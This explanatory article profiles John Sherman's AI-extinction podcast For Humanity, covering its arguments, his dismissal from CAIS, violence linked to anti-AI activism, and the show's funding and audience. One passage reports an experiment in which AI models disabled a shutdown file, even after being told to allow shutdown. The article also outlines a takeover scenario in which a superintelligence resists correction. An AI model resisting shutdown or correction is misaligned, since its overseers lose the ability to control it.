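# For Humanity: John Sherman's podcast on AI extinction risk for a general audience

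## The launch in 2023 and the case the show makes to lay listeners

*For Humanity* is a podcast and YouTube show about extinction risk, the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes the death of all humans. John Sherman, a former television journalist from Baltimore, hosts it for people with no background in technology. He released a trailer on October 25, 2023 and the first full episode, "Please Look Up", five days later, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity*, a catalog of the show's episode notes. The show began as a sideline to his day job and is now the main show of the AI Risk Network, a YouTube channel and group of shows that Sherman runs through a Baltimore nonprofit, GuardRailNow.

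### Sherman and the TIME essay

Sherman came to AI from local investigative reporting. In 2004 the Baltimore station WBAL-TV won a Peabody Award, a leading American broadcasting prize, for an investigation he worked on as writer and reporter. A resident's tip led the station to discover that a sewage plant in Centreville, Maryland, was leaking up to hundreds of thousands of gallons of untreated sewage into the Chesapeake Bay, and that falsified documents hid the leak. According to the Peabody Awards' *Chesapeake Bay Pollution Investigation*, Sherman's team traced the cover-up to planned housing developments that stood to enrich people in town politics. The reporting helped stall the building and contributed to the removal of officials. Sherman later told a similar story about AI companies, in which insiders profit while the public bears a danger that nobody has explained to it.

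Sherman later opened Storyfarm, a video company, and was its chief executive when he launched the podcast. In November 2023, a friend profiling him for Brockel Press asked what had drawn him to such a dark subject. Sherman, who called himself "an optimist to my core", answered that one article on TIME's website had changed his view of the future in March 2023, just after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model.

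The article was Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). Yudkowsky, who has worked on AI safety for more than twenty years, was responding to an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He refused to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and he argued that governments should be willing to enforce it by airstrike on a rogue data center.

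The Brockel Press profile ran under the headline "Literally, everyone on earth will die". The words come from Yudkowsky's essay, but the headline leaves out his condition and his hedge. In the full sentence, which Business Insider quotes, he writes that many researchers, including himself, expect this as "the most likely result" of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present circumstances.

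Another passage in the essay comes close to a rationale for the show Sherman later made. Yudkowsky writes that he has heard from friends that people outside the industry, when first told of the danger, tend to answer "maybe we should not build AGI, then", and that this gave him a flash of hope. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post of extracts, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), tried the essay on four friends who did not work on AI. One could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone but deferred to the experts and favored a drastic slowdown. Another found the danger intuitive but thought the essay was overwrought and its argument was missing steps. Four friends are too few to generalize from, but Sherman's argument is designed to produce the first friend's reaction, since it relies far more on who is worried than on how the disaster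 would happen.

### What the researchers fear

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Engineers would not write either one rule by rule, as they do ordinary programs. Developers train today's leading systems on enormous amounts of data, which produces a mass of numbers whose workings they can only partly trace. This creates two research problems, and Sherman gave each an early episode. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and interpretability means finding out what goes on inside it.

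People can correct a faulty system as long as they are more capable than it is. The fear is that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could prevent the correction, and would have a reason to, because being corrected would stop it from reaching those goals. Yudkowsky claims that such a system would not care about people, and the argument does not require it to hate them. He adds that after a first failure, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead".

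People who share the worry disagree about how certain the outcome is. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* reports that Yudkowsky compares the inevitability of this to the laws of physics. Kat Woods, an advocate who later appeared on *For Humanity*, took a milder position on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that people should build such AI once they know how to do it safely, but that they don't yet know how.

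By the time Sherman launched the show, leaders of major AI companies had publicly shared the concern about extinction. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of AI wiping out humanity, alongside such dangers as pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), the announcement on the forum LessWrong, adds Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google, "but notably not Meta".

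### The argument, premise by premise

Sherman's case has barely changed since the first episode. In the spring of 2026 he put it to a guest who had never heard it, and the notes in The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* record the steps. (They also record an argument from curiosity.) With the conclusion that the 2023 notes supply, the case runs:

1. The companies building advanced AI say that it could cause human extinction.
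2. Leading scientists agree.
3. The builders admit that they do not fully understand or control what they are building.
4. Therefore the public must be told, and should act.

The CAIS statement supports the first premise well, provided that "could" means a risk worth taking seriously. It puts no number on the risk.

The second premise is accurate only if it says "many", because leading AI researchers disagree about the risk. Sherman's sixth episode, from December 2023, replays a public debate held in Toronto that June. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI is an extinction risk, while Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argued that it is not. Sherman aired both cases, though he renamed the sides "Team Save Us" and "Team Kill Us".

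The show has often stated the third premise more strongly than the evidence supports. According to the notes to episode 3, "no one has any clue" how the systems work inside. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic employee who runs the research group Palisade, gave Sherman a more measured account in 2026. He said that interpretability has made real progress, and that researchers can now tell when a model is considering whether it is being tested, even if its output gives no hint. But he said the field remains far from where it needs to be, and that engineers now ship code that AI agents wrote and no human has read in full.

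For much of its first year, the show's notes said it would only string together "the existing facts" and underscore "the unthinkable probable outcome, the end of all life on earth". The facts Sherman cites support calling that outcome possible, but calling it probable is his own judgment. In September 2024 he put his P(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, at 75%. In April 2026 he gave 75–80%, on a timeline of two to five years.

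In the notes to episode 7, Sherman objects that "30-something tech dudes" believe they have permission to gamble with other people's children, and answers, "They do not have this authorization." This argument is about consent, and it would have force even at a P(doom) of 5%.

The weakest part of the pitch is the time frame. According to the notes to the first episode, AI companies openly concede that their products could kill everyone "in as soon as 2-10 years". Within weeks the figure had become "as soon as 2 years", and the description on Apple Podcasts in 2026 again reads "2-10 years". None of these notes names an executive who said so, and the CAIS statement, which the heads of three leading laboratories signed, has no time frame. Company leaders do predict when the technology will arrive; according to the notes to episode 57, from January 2025, Altman expected AGI that year. Sherman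 seems to have combined a forecast of that kind with the undated admission about extinction, so the figure is best read as his own and not the companies'. The two years have since passed, but that does not refute the claim, because "as soon as" gives only the earliest date.

### Whether the builders' warnings count as evidence

Sherman treats the warnings in the first premise as a confession. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, regards them as a strange habit of speech that also benefits the companies. In an interview published as PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he lists several ways they may help. Investors worry less about revenue if a firm might be making the most powerful tool ever built. Engineers in San Francisco, many of whom already think in these terms, are easier to recruit. Calls for regulation may also produce rules that large companies can meet but smaller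 rivals cannot.

Newport's evidence is mostly about timing. He says executives spent months predicting the end of white-collar jobs, then reversed themselves around the time OpenAI and Anthropic began talking to bankers about going public, and moved on to warning about superintelligence. He also cites Anthropic's model Mythos, which the company called too dangerous to release before releasing a version with added guardrails some weeks later. Newport, who has studied such models, thinks Mythos was not a great leap in finding or exploiting software flaws.

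Newport, however, attributes the warnings more to Silicon Valley culture than to commercial motives. He says talk of machines replacing humanity has become normal there and, for many, "quasi-religious", and he doubts that the companies are playing "some grand game of 4D chess". If so, the executives largely mean what they say, and Sherman is right to take them at their word. But his argument is still weakened, because many signatures on a statement are less persuasive if the signatories absorbed their belief from the same social circle rather than reaching it independently.

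Jerry Kaplan goes further and rejects the extinction premise itself. Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, and teaches at Stanford. In Claire Lehmann's interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026), he calls it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, realize that they are being exploited and wipe out humanity. He wants public debate to focus on near-term risks, such as cybersecurity and product liability. His dissent is one more reason to keep the "many" in Sherman's second premise. But he is rebutting a story about conscious, resentful machines, while the argument that moved Sherman in 2023 requires only a very capable system with the wrong goals and no reliable way to stop it.

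Sherman's side answers the charge of self-interest by saying that people with nothing to sell give the same warning. Hinton had just left Google when he signed the CAIS statement, and Bengio is a university professor. Ladish pointed to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who reportedly gave up a large amount of equity to speak freely, which is hard to explain as marketing. Other departures are weaker evidence, because a resignation alone does not show why someone left. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike quit OpenAI in May 2024, Robert Wright and Liron Shapira asked in a conversation for the NonZero Newsletter (2024) whether this was part of a larger pattern. The answer from Sherman's side also does not fully address Newport's point about culture, because people who leave a laboratory keep the beliefs they absorbed there.

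Experiments are better evidence here than testimony. Ladish told Sherman about one in which his team had AI models solve math problems on a virtual computer. Partway through, a notice appeared that the machine was about to shut down. Models found the file that controlled the shutdown and disabled it so that they could finish. The team then explicitly instructed the models to allow the shutdown even if tasks remained, but they still rewrote the file a meaningful share of the time. Ladish did not present this as a catastrophe. He said current models do not yet appear to have strong long-term goals, which leaves some time. The result supports the third premise, about control, without relying on what executives believe, but it does not establish how likely extinction is.

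### Tone and guests, episodes 1 to 65

The early episodes ran between about 28 and 53 minutes and came out roughly once a week, most with a short trailer a few days ahead. Sherman built several of them from clips of researchers, with his own commentary in between. He sounds more like an angry parent than a reporter. The notes to episode 1 open with "How bout we choose not to just all die?", and those to episode 2 explain human values as "stuff like, don't kill humans". Sherman promises "regular people" that they will meet "the heroes and villains" and learn what they can do. For episode 7 he asked ordinary mothers what they thought about AI and extinction, saying listeners had heard enough from tech experts. Yudkowsky's essay makes the same appeal, ending on children "who did not choose this and did not do anything wrong".

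Sherman has described the show as "not journalism. But it's not opinion either", and by August 2024 as a long public service announcement. He acted more like a campaigner. In episode 41, he and Shapira went line by line through a New York Times column by David Brooks that had infuriated Sherman. For episode 56, he went to Washington with two members of Pause AI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful systems, and lobbied congressional staff. In *John Sherman on the psychological experience of learning about x-risk*, an episode of the podcast Consistently Candid, he and the host compared their experiences of first encountering the arguments and discussed which messages might engage more people.

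By 2025 most episodes were long interviews, often over an hour and a half. The main guests of the opening weeks and of the period from August 2024 to May 2025 fall into these groups:

| Kind of guest | Who appeared (episode) |
|---|---|
| Researchers and heads of research groups | Roman Yampolskiy (4, 5, 44), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research (47), Connor Leahy of Conjecture (54), Max Winga (57), Esben Kran of Apart Research (61) |
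| Activists and advocates | Liron Shapira (41, 44), Holly Elmore of Pause AI US (48), Tara Steele of the Safe AI for Children Alliance (58), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (62) |
| People who welcome advanced AI on some terms | Daniel Faggella (46), Jad Tarifi of Integral AI (59) |
| Journalists | Kevin Roose of the New York Times (65) |
| People from outside the field | Mothers (7), the actor Erik Passoja (42), the parents of Suchir Balaji (63), a seventh grader with his mother and teacher (64) |

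Yampolskiy, who directs a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, was the first researcher Sherman interviewed at length, in two parts in November 2023. Sherman asked many questions a layperson might ask, such as why more people are not upset, how employees of AI companies go back to work each day, and how to talk to children about the risk. He also asked what would follow if the worried researchers were wrong. When Yampolskiy returned in September 2024 to debate Shapira, his P(doom) was 99.999% and Shapira's was 50%. Lay listeners could fairly conclude that these numbers reflect conviction and that there is no agreed method for calculating them.

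In its notes, the show was still billed as "solely" about extinction, but it had already begun to cover other subjects. Passoja talked about actors' rights over their digital likenesses, and Steele about deepfakes. The April 2025 episode about Suchir Balaji strayed furthest, and has little bearing on whether AI will kill everyone. Balaji was a researcher who left OpenAI in August 2024, publicly accused it of breaking copyright law, and died that November. His parents dispute the official finding of suicide, which the authorities have reaffirmed. The episode, which Sherman titled "Justice For Suchir", is the kind of emotional television he knew well.

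Episode 64, later the same month, returned to the theme with a seventh grader who had won awards as a student author and was worried about AI. He appeared with his mother and his teacher, and the show ran an hour and 42 minutes, slightly longer than episode 65 with Kevin Roose, dated May 12, 2025. Roose, a technology columnist writing a book on the rise of AGI, talked about what the public still fails to understand. In the episode notes, Sherman called the Roose episode a landmark and announced his new job at CAIS.

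## The 2025 appointment at the Center for AI Safety and its end

The job that Sherman announced in the Roose episode was Director of Public Engagement at CAIS, which published the 2023 extinction statement. CAIS also made him its national spokesperson, available for interviews with podcasts, broadcasters and newspapers. According to CAIS's press release, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, he would start a network of podcasts that used humor and parental instinct to reach people far from universities and policy offices. CAIS also planned emotional video advertisements, work with influencers, print placements and grassroots organizing. It wanted to make AI risk a "kitchen-table conversation" across the country. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director, said that the public deserved to know what was going on with superintelligence and to have a say in it.

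In the release, Sherman said that human extinction from AI "is quite literally your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". The 2023 statement had no such graphic imagery, but CAIS put Sherman's words in its own press release, so it evidently accepted that kind of language from a spokesperson. He asked readers only to talk about AI risk at home, and said that anyone who could do that was "already part of the solution".

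### The remark about the labs

CAIS dismissed Sherman within weeks. He still had the CAIS title on May 12, 2025 and no longer had it on June 5. Liron Shapira, host of the show Doom Debates, made the dismissal public in a post on X. The cause was a remark Sherman had made on a podcast before he took the job. It resurfaced in a compilation of clips.

Two paraphrases of the remark differ on whether Sherman was predicting attacks on AI labs or calling for them. A critic of the dismissal reported him as saying that members of the public *would* try to destroy the labs if they understood how great the danger was. A defender of the dismissal reported him as saying that people *should* burn the labs down and that the employees should go to jail for attempted murder.

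The remark is a prediction about public anger if the word is "would", but a justification of arson if it is "should". The prediction fits the rest of Sherman's pitch, in which the public stays calm only because nobody has told it the facts. Neither paraphrase has Sherman urging people to act, which a call to violence requires. American law requires even more before the government may punish advocacy. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision, the speaker must intend to bring about imminent lawless action and be likely to succeed.

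Sherman's remark seems better read as a prediction, because the harsher summary drops the condition about what the public understands. But the word "would" alone doesn't show that a statement is only a prediction. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quotes a September 2024 statement by Guido Reichstadter, a cofounder of the protest group Stop AI. He wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". Reichstadter was plainly justifying the killing, since he presented it as proportionate. Sherman, as his defenders report him, made no such judgment. But he left listeners to draw an awkward inference, because he spent hours telling them that everyone ought to understand the danger and then said that people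 who understood it would attack the labs.

### Surrender, responsibility or a bad fit

The dismissal started a dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The first complaint was that CAIS had given in to a pressure campaign. On this view, a movement that values truth should not drop someone for a defensible statement, and doing so was also poor public relations because it suggested the campaigners had a point. One listener said the podcast had not made them any more violent, and thought the remark was understandable from a host who talks for hours about stakes this large.

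CAIS had posted about the decision on X, and another forum member thought its wording could be read in only two ways. Either CAIS was giving in to the public, or it considered such statements grounds for firing Sherman and had not known that he made them. Neither reading reflects well on CAIS, which had wanted Sherman because of episodes that had been public for a year and a half.

One commenter defended the dismissal by arguing that a public speaker addresses everyone who is listening, including people who are impressionable or unwell, and has to consider what the most extreme of them might infer. The commenter called Sherman's remark dangerously close to incitement and pointed to the Zizians, a small group that grew out of the same Bay Area circles as much of the AI-safety movement and had been linked to as many as six deaths. The commenter conceded that ideas were only part of the explanation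 for that violence. An opponent answered that incitement has a legal meaning, that Sherman's words came nowhere near it, and that he bore no moral responsibility for what a listener might do. The first commenter replied that the question was whether the words were responsible, which the law does not decide. That seems right, but it leaves open how much a speaker must leave unsaid because a very rare listener might act on it, and neither side offered a way to measure that.

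A third position was that people need to say what Sherman said, but perhaps from a different organization. An advocacy group sometimes compromises on its message to build alliances and pass legislation, and one employee's comment can make everyone else's work harder. Another forum member guessed that CAIS was protecting its standing with large donors, since it was one of perhaps two groups that spoke openly about extinction and still looked respectable enough to attract their money. That member was very uncertain but still thought the dismissal was a mistake.

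This third position is the most persuasive because it holds whether or not Sherman endorsed arson. A national spokesperson's old remarks cause problems for his employer whatever he meant by them, and a legislator's aide who sees the clip will not listen to the whole episode for context. The same reasoning suggests that CAIS should not have given him that particular job, or should have listened to more of the show first.

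The dismissal was also less inconsistent with the "slaughtered" statement than it may look. An organization can tolerate graphic language about what AI might do to people, as in that statement, but none about what people might do to a company's buildings and, by extension, its staff, as in the remark about the labs.

### Sam Kirchner and Stop AI

A case much closer to the show soon became relevant to the argument about unstable listeners. On November 21, 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat from Sam Kirchner, the other cofounder of Stop AI. According to the group, Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds, and had renounced nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him, told the police and warned the major AI companies. He then disappeared, leaving his door unlocked and his laptop and phone behind. Police said he might be armed. Kirchner was still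 missing when Techdirt published Weiss-Blatt's article.

Kirchner had been a guest on *For Humanity*. In episode 49, "Go to Jail to Stop AI", from October 2024, he told Sherman that a criminal record did not matter if everyone would soon be dead. The show promoted the episode with his line "I'm willing to DIE for this" and his wish for a prosecutor who would charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. In December 2024 Sherman released a documentary made with Stop AI, "Near Midnight in Suicide City", which drew about 60,000 views. The episode and the documentary were both online when CAIS hired Sherman, and he deleted them after Kirchner disappeared.

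Sherman also wrote publicly to Kirchner, "Please do not, for any reason, try to use violence," adding that it "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". The plea is hard to reconcile with the idea that he wanted anyone to attack a lab, although he made it six months after losing his job and under very different circumstances.

Weiss-Blatt argues that talk of imminent doom creates conditions in which vulnerable people can radicalize. Kirchner's statements fit that account, since he repeatedly argued that ordinary limits were unimportant because extinction was near. But they are not evidence that *For Humanity* influenced him. When he came on the show, he had already cofounded a group devoted to blockading OpenAI and had been arrested for it, or expected to be. The fairer criticism is that Sherman treated a man in that state of mind as an inspiring guest and used Kirchner's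 most extreme lines as advertising.

### The attack on Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, injuring no one. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder and arson. The Justice Department alleged that he then tried to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill the people inside (Axios, *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence*, 2026). Authorities found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would cause human extinction and threatened murder (Angelo, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, Fortune, 2026).

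Moreno-Gama therefore appears to have held the belief that Sherman spreads, but neither Angelo nor PauseAI connects him to Sherman or to *For Humanity*. His known tie is to PauseAI's public chat server. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. Moderators had warned him about one that they found ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally" and banned him.

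The attack on Altman does not prove Sherman or his critics right, and the reactions to it fit Sherman's prediction poorly. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes people outside the field celebrating the attack while AI-safety insiders rebuked it. Shapira said at the start of a Doom Debates episode a few days later that the first response among people worried about extinction was that this was horrible and not what they wanted. If understanding the danger led people to attack labs, the insiders should have been the ones celebrating. The public was angry, and Angelo quotes comments such as "He's not scared enough", but much of the anger came from concerns other than extinction, including jobs, electricity bills and children's safety. Days before the attack, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data center, and left a sign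 opposing data centers.

The attack is only one case in support of the critics, and Axios found no clear trend of AI-related violence at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who considers extinction likely, points out in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that the direction of influence is also unclear. Rhetoric on the server may have affected Moreno-Gama, or he may have sought out the server because of what he already believed.

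PauseAI claims that organized, peaceful movements prevent violence, because without them desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Moreno-Gama, who took part in no organized movement, fits that description, but Kirchner had helped found one explicitly committed to nonviolence. Still, his colleagues noticed the change in him and raised the alarm, and an isolated man would have had no colleagues to do so.

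### Calls to tone down the rhetoric

Altman responded to the attack with a blog post urging people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Both men stood to benefit from less criticism, and Altman had helped to make warnings about AI respectable. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that he wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, eight years before he signed the CAIS statement.

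Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University and has less at stake, argued in July 2026 that AI leaders should be open about the risks but avoid doomerism, and should base their account on facts instead of fear. That advice is little help to someone who sincerely believes, as Sherman does, that the most accurate description of the facts is also the most frightening.

Mowshowitz offers that person a more usable rule. He would keep blunt statements of cause and effect, including "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", as long as the speaker believes them. He would drop words that assign guilt, such as "murderer" and "evil", even if the speaker thinks they are accurate, and any suggestion that the labs brought violence on themselves or that failing to stop them makes violence inevitable. He rejects an argument he has often heard from people who dismiss the danger, that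 anyone who truly expected extinction would resort to violence. He quotes Nate Soares's reply: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

Sherman's "slaughtered" statement is probably acceptable under this rule, though lurid, because it describes an outcome without accusing anyone of wanting it. The remark about the labs is harder to judge. It is phrased as a conditional prediction, which Mowshowitz allows when the speaker is very confident, but it is close in meaning to "what did you expect", which he wants people to stop saying. Kirchner's talk of attempted murder, which Sherman's show used as promotion, clearly breaks the rule.

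### The role in June 2026

On June 8, 2026, CAIS named Rochelle Nadhiri Head of Public Engagement, a post nearly identical to Sherman's. Nadhiri had run communications at the brokerage Robinhood and managed a $50 million research fund at Meta. The Center for AI Safety (2026) said she would turn its research into "narratives that reach and move audiences beyond the technical community" and put her in charge of media relations and public messaging. By then CAIS had a new president, Devin Kim, and had just launched an institute focused on national security, so the change of style may be due as much to new management as to Sherman's dismissal.

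Nadhiri's audience still includes the general public, but CAIS now lists the public alongside policy, journalism and technology. The announcement does not contain the word "extinction". In her statement, Nadhiri called AI safety "a concrete challenge impacting real institutions, real policy decisions, and real lives".

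## The AI Risk Network, its money and its audience

After Sherman lost his job at CAIS, the podcasts he was supposed to start there became the AI Risk Network, which GuardRailNow runs as a tax-exempt charity. He announced the new nonprofit in June 2025, near the end of episode 66, just after telling viewers that violence is never acceptable. The next episode gave a first look at the network, under the slogan "five shows, one mission".

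Brockel Press introduced *For Humanity* in November 2023 with the subtitle "an AI Safety Podcast", but by episode 69, in the second half of 2025, Sherman was calling it "An AI Risk Podcast". The newer name probably suits lay listeners better, since "AI safety" is the name of a research field and could be taken to mean that AI is safe.

On Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, the AI Risk Network describes the four sister shows. *Warning Shots* covers the week's AI news. *Last Laugh*, which Sherman hosts, uses comedians to break through denial. *Unsafe Mode* offers families practical safety steps, and *Am I?* is about whether AI systems could be conscious. The last two are only loosely connected to extinction. Whether an AI is conscious doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

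Sherman presents The AI Risk Network's *Warning Shots* with Liron Shapira and Michael Zafiris, who runs the YouTube channel Lethal Intelligence. Episodes last about half an hour, and the show had reached its 35th by March 29, 2026. That week the three discussed a humanoid robot's visit to the White House, Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centers, and an attack on a popular AI software package that stole developers' passwords.

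### Guests from June 2025 to February 2026

The main show began to attract better-known guests. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, appeared in October 2025. He said the chief executive of a major AI company had told him the best hope for a good future was a "Chernobyl-scale AI disaster", because only that would wake the world up in time. The episode notes do not name the executive, so outsiders cannot check the story. If it is accurate, it supports Sherman's claim that the people building AI know more about the danger than many published statements convey.

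Liv Boeree, a poker champion who has long spoken about AI risk, came on the show in November to discuss how competition pushes companies toward bad outcomes. Bill Foster, a congressman and former particle physicist, followed in December. According to the AI Risk Network, he argued that Congress is built to respond too slowly and discussed verifying who uses large amounts of computing power as a possible safety net. In February 2026, David Krueger, an AI professor who had a role in the 2023 CAIS statement, said the world had less than five years to change course. He had just founded a nonprofit, Evitable, because he thought research alone would not be enough.

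Two other guests discussed topics that had little to do with extinction. One was Cameron Berg, a research scientist at AE Studio, who appeared in episode 66 with recordings of a leading AI model that he had asked to focus repeatedly on its own focus. He also demonstrated that switching features linked to deception inside a model could change its statements about itself from "just a machine" to "I'm aware". This is evidence that such statements depend on the model's internal settings, but it is much weaker evidence of experience, because a model trained on human writing has learned how people talk about being aware.

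Dorothy Bartomeo, a mother of five and a mechanic, appeared on February 28, 2026. She had started using ChatGPT for help with coding and came to regard one version of it as her "AI husband". She said that when OpenAI replaced that version, she felt grief and contacted crisis support.

### The money

The Manifund page lists $198,728 in funding received. CAIS gave $160,000 of that, or about four fifths. Louis Berman, an author whose book the show had advertised, gave $25,000. He was on the board by March 2026. Private donors gave the remaining $14,000 or so.

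CAIS, Sherman's former employer, was therefore the network's largest known backer. The page does not date the gift, but within weeks of his dismissal Sherman described the nonprofit as newly funded, and the notes to episodes 68 and 69 directed viewers to CAIS's website to demand AI safety laws. If CAIS gave the money after dismissing him, it did much what some of his defenders had suggested and let him deliver the message from a different organization.

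When a commenter, Ryan Kidd, asked what a further donation would fund, the network's writer and editor, Lindsay Langenhoven, answered that "our current four podcast shows" cost about $50,000 a month and that new money would go toward salaries and advertising. At that rate, $199,000 would cover about four months. The page lists a team of six: Sherman, two managers, a YouTube specialist, a video editor and Langenhoven.

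*For Humanity* was still releasing episodes in June 2026, so the network must have found other income or cut its spending. Its smaller sources of income have included monthly donations of $1 to $100, a sponsorship from the news service Ground News in 2025, and a paid tier of its newsletter in 2026. Sherman also held a public fundraiser and asked for $300,000 in *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, but by June 2026 he had raised only $250, from one supporter. GuardRailNow's Form 990, the annual tax return that American charities file, would be a better guide to its income than these figures.

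Sherman had hoped for far more money. In early 2025 he interviewed Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute had received more than $650 million in cryptocurrency from a single donor in 2021. Sherman asked why the institute was not spending it, then asked for $10 million for media projects that he would direct. He was convinced that this would have people on every street in America talking about the risk at dinner within six months. At $50,000 a month, $10 million would fund the network for more than sixteen years.

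### Subscribers, ratings and viewers

GuardRailNow says its podcasts and videos "reach millions". Sherman's YouTube channel reportedly had more than 150,000 subscribers by May 2025. But in June 2026, more than two and a half years after its launch, *For Humanity* had only nine ratings on Apple Podcasts, averaging 4.4 stars. On Castbox, a smaller podcast app, the show had 21 subscribers and 161 plays. *Warning Shots* had no reviews on Audible after 35 episodes, and none of the AI Risk Network's recent newsletters listed on Reletter had more than five reactions.

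These figures can all be true, since few podcast listeners leave ratings and Castbox is a minor outlet. But they suggest that the audio audience is small and that any mass audience is on YouTube. The subscriber count is weak evidence of a mass audience, because it includes people who subscribed but no longer watch. *Subscriber count graphs of popular youtubers on ASI risk* (2026), a list on LessWrong that tracks the network alongside eight similar channels, argues for looking at how fast a channel gains subscribers instead of how many it has. It lists Zafiris's Lethal Intelligence at 162,000 subscribers in March 2026, so the reported figure for Sherman's channel would not be unusual in this field.

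Very little is public about who watches. Sherman wants to reach people who have never thought about AI risk, but a channel like his could easily attract mostly people who already agree. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker who makes AI-safety videos, has the impression that people who watch such videos on YouTube tend to subscribe to all the channels. If so, many of Sherman's viewers also watch Shapira. Jon Billow, whose firm installs electrical equipment in data centers and on Navy ships, is at least one sign of a wider audience. He emailed Sherman to say that AI forecasters were ignoring construction delays, and he became a guest in May 2026.

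### Whether the views were bought

A commenter on the Manifund page noticed that the network's videos had "tons of views" but extremely few likes. Most other channels the commenter followed had about twenty times as many likes relative to their views. "It feels like the views are bought," the commenter wrote, and asked for an explanation. Langenhoven replied that likes are optional and that engagement varies widely. She added that the team had "recently prioritized reach", especially since its rebrand, but did not say whether it had paid for views.

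That could mean either paid promotion or fake views. In paid promotion, a channel pays YouTube to show its video as an advertisement. Real people see it, and YouTube counts a view if they watch enough of it. Fake views come from software or from people hired to click, and YouTube forbids them. Both practices produce many views and few likes, because people rarely like a video they did not choose to watch. Trazzi, discussing AI-safety podcasts in general, gave the example of a video with 20,000 views and 50 likes, a ratio of 0.25%. He put that at 20 to 40 times too low for a video without promotion.

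Paid promotion is the more likely explanation. Langenhoven had listed advertising among the costs that donations would cover, and the notes to episode 66 had promised that "every cent" would go to getting more viewers. There is no public evidence of fake views, though a low number of likes doesn't rule them out. It also doesn't show how many views the network paid for. The channel's private YouTube statistics would show this, because they list advertising as a separate source of traffic.

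Buying advertisements is legitimate for a group whose purpose is to reach people who are not looking for it. But a promoted view shows only that YouTube delivered the video to someone, not that the person wanted it or will return for the next episode.

### What a dollar buys

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to compare AI-safety video channels by cost. GiveWell is a charity evaluator known for publishing its calculations. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

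Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total minutes watched. Qa is the quality of the audience, with a randomly chosen person rated 1 and people with more influence or resources rated higher. Qf is how well the video conveys its message compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a British explainer of AI safety. Qm is how much the rater agrees with the message, on a scale from −1 to 1. Abramovitch and Chen then divide by cost, counting creators' unpaid time at a market rate and subtracting any revenue.

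Good channels came out at 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of attention per dollar. By their estimate, a dollar would buy about 8 unadjusted minutes through YouTube advertising alone, or about 10 by paying people the average global wage to watch. Mox, which set up a fellowship for AI-safety video makers, uses a figure of about 120 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch and Chen rated the AI Risk Network as a single channel, so *For Humanity* has no score of its own. Michael Dickens, who recalculated their results in the comments, put the network at 8 views per dollar, sixth of ten. It did better on time watched because its videos are long. Dickens also published scores that combine views with minutes. These scores imply that the network's viewer-minutes per dollar, before quality weights, were almost exactly average among the ten channels.

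That result depends heavily on how much of each video people watch. Abramovitch and Chen assumed 33% for creators who did not supply data. Trazzi objected that this was far too high for podcasts, since viewers watched only about 12% of his most popular ones.

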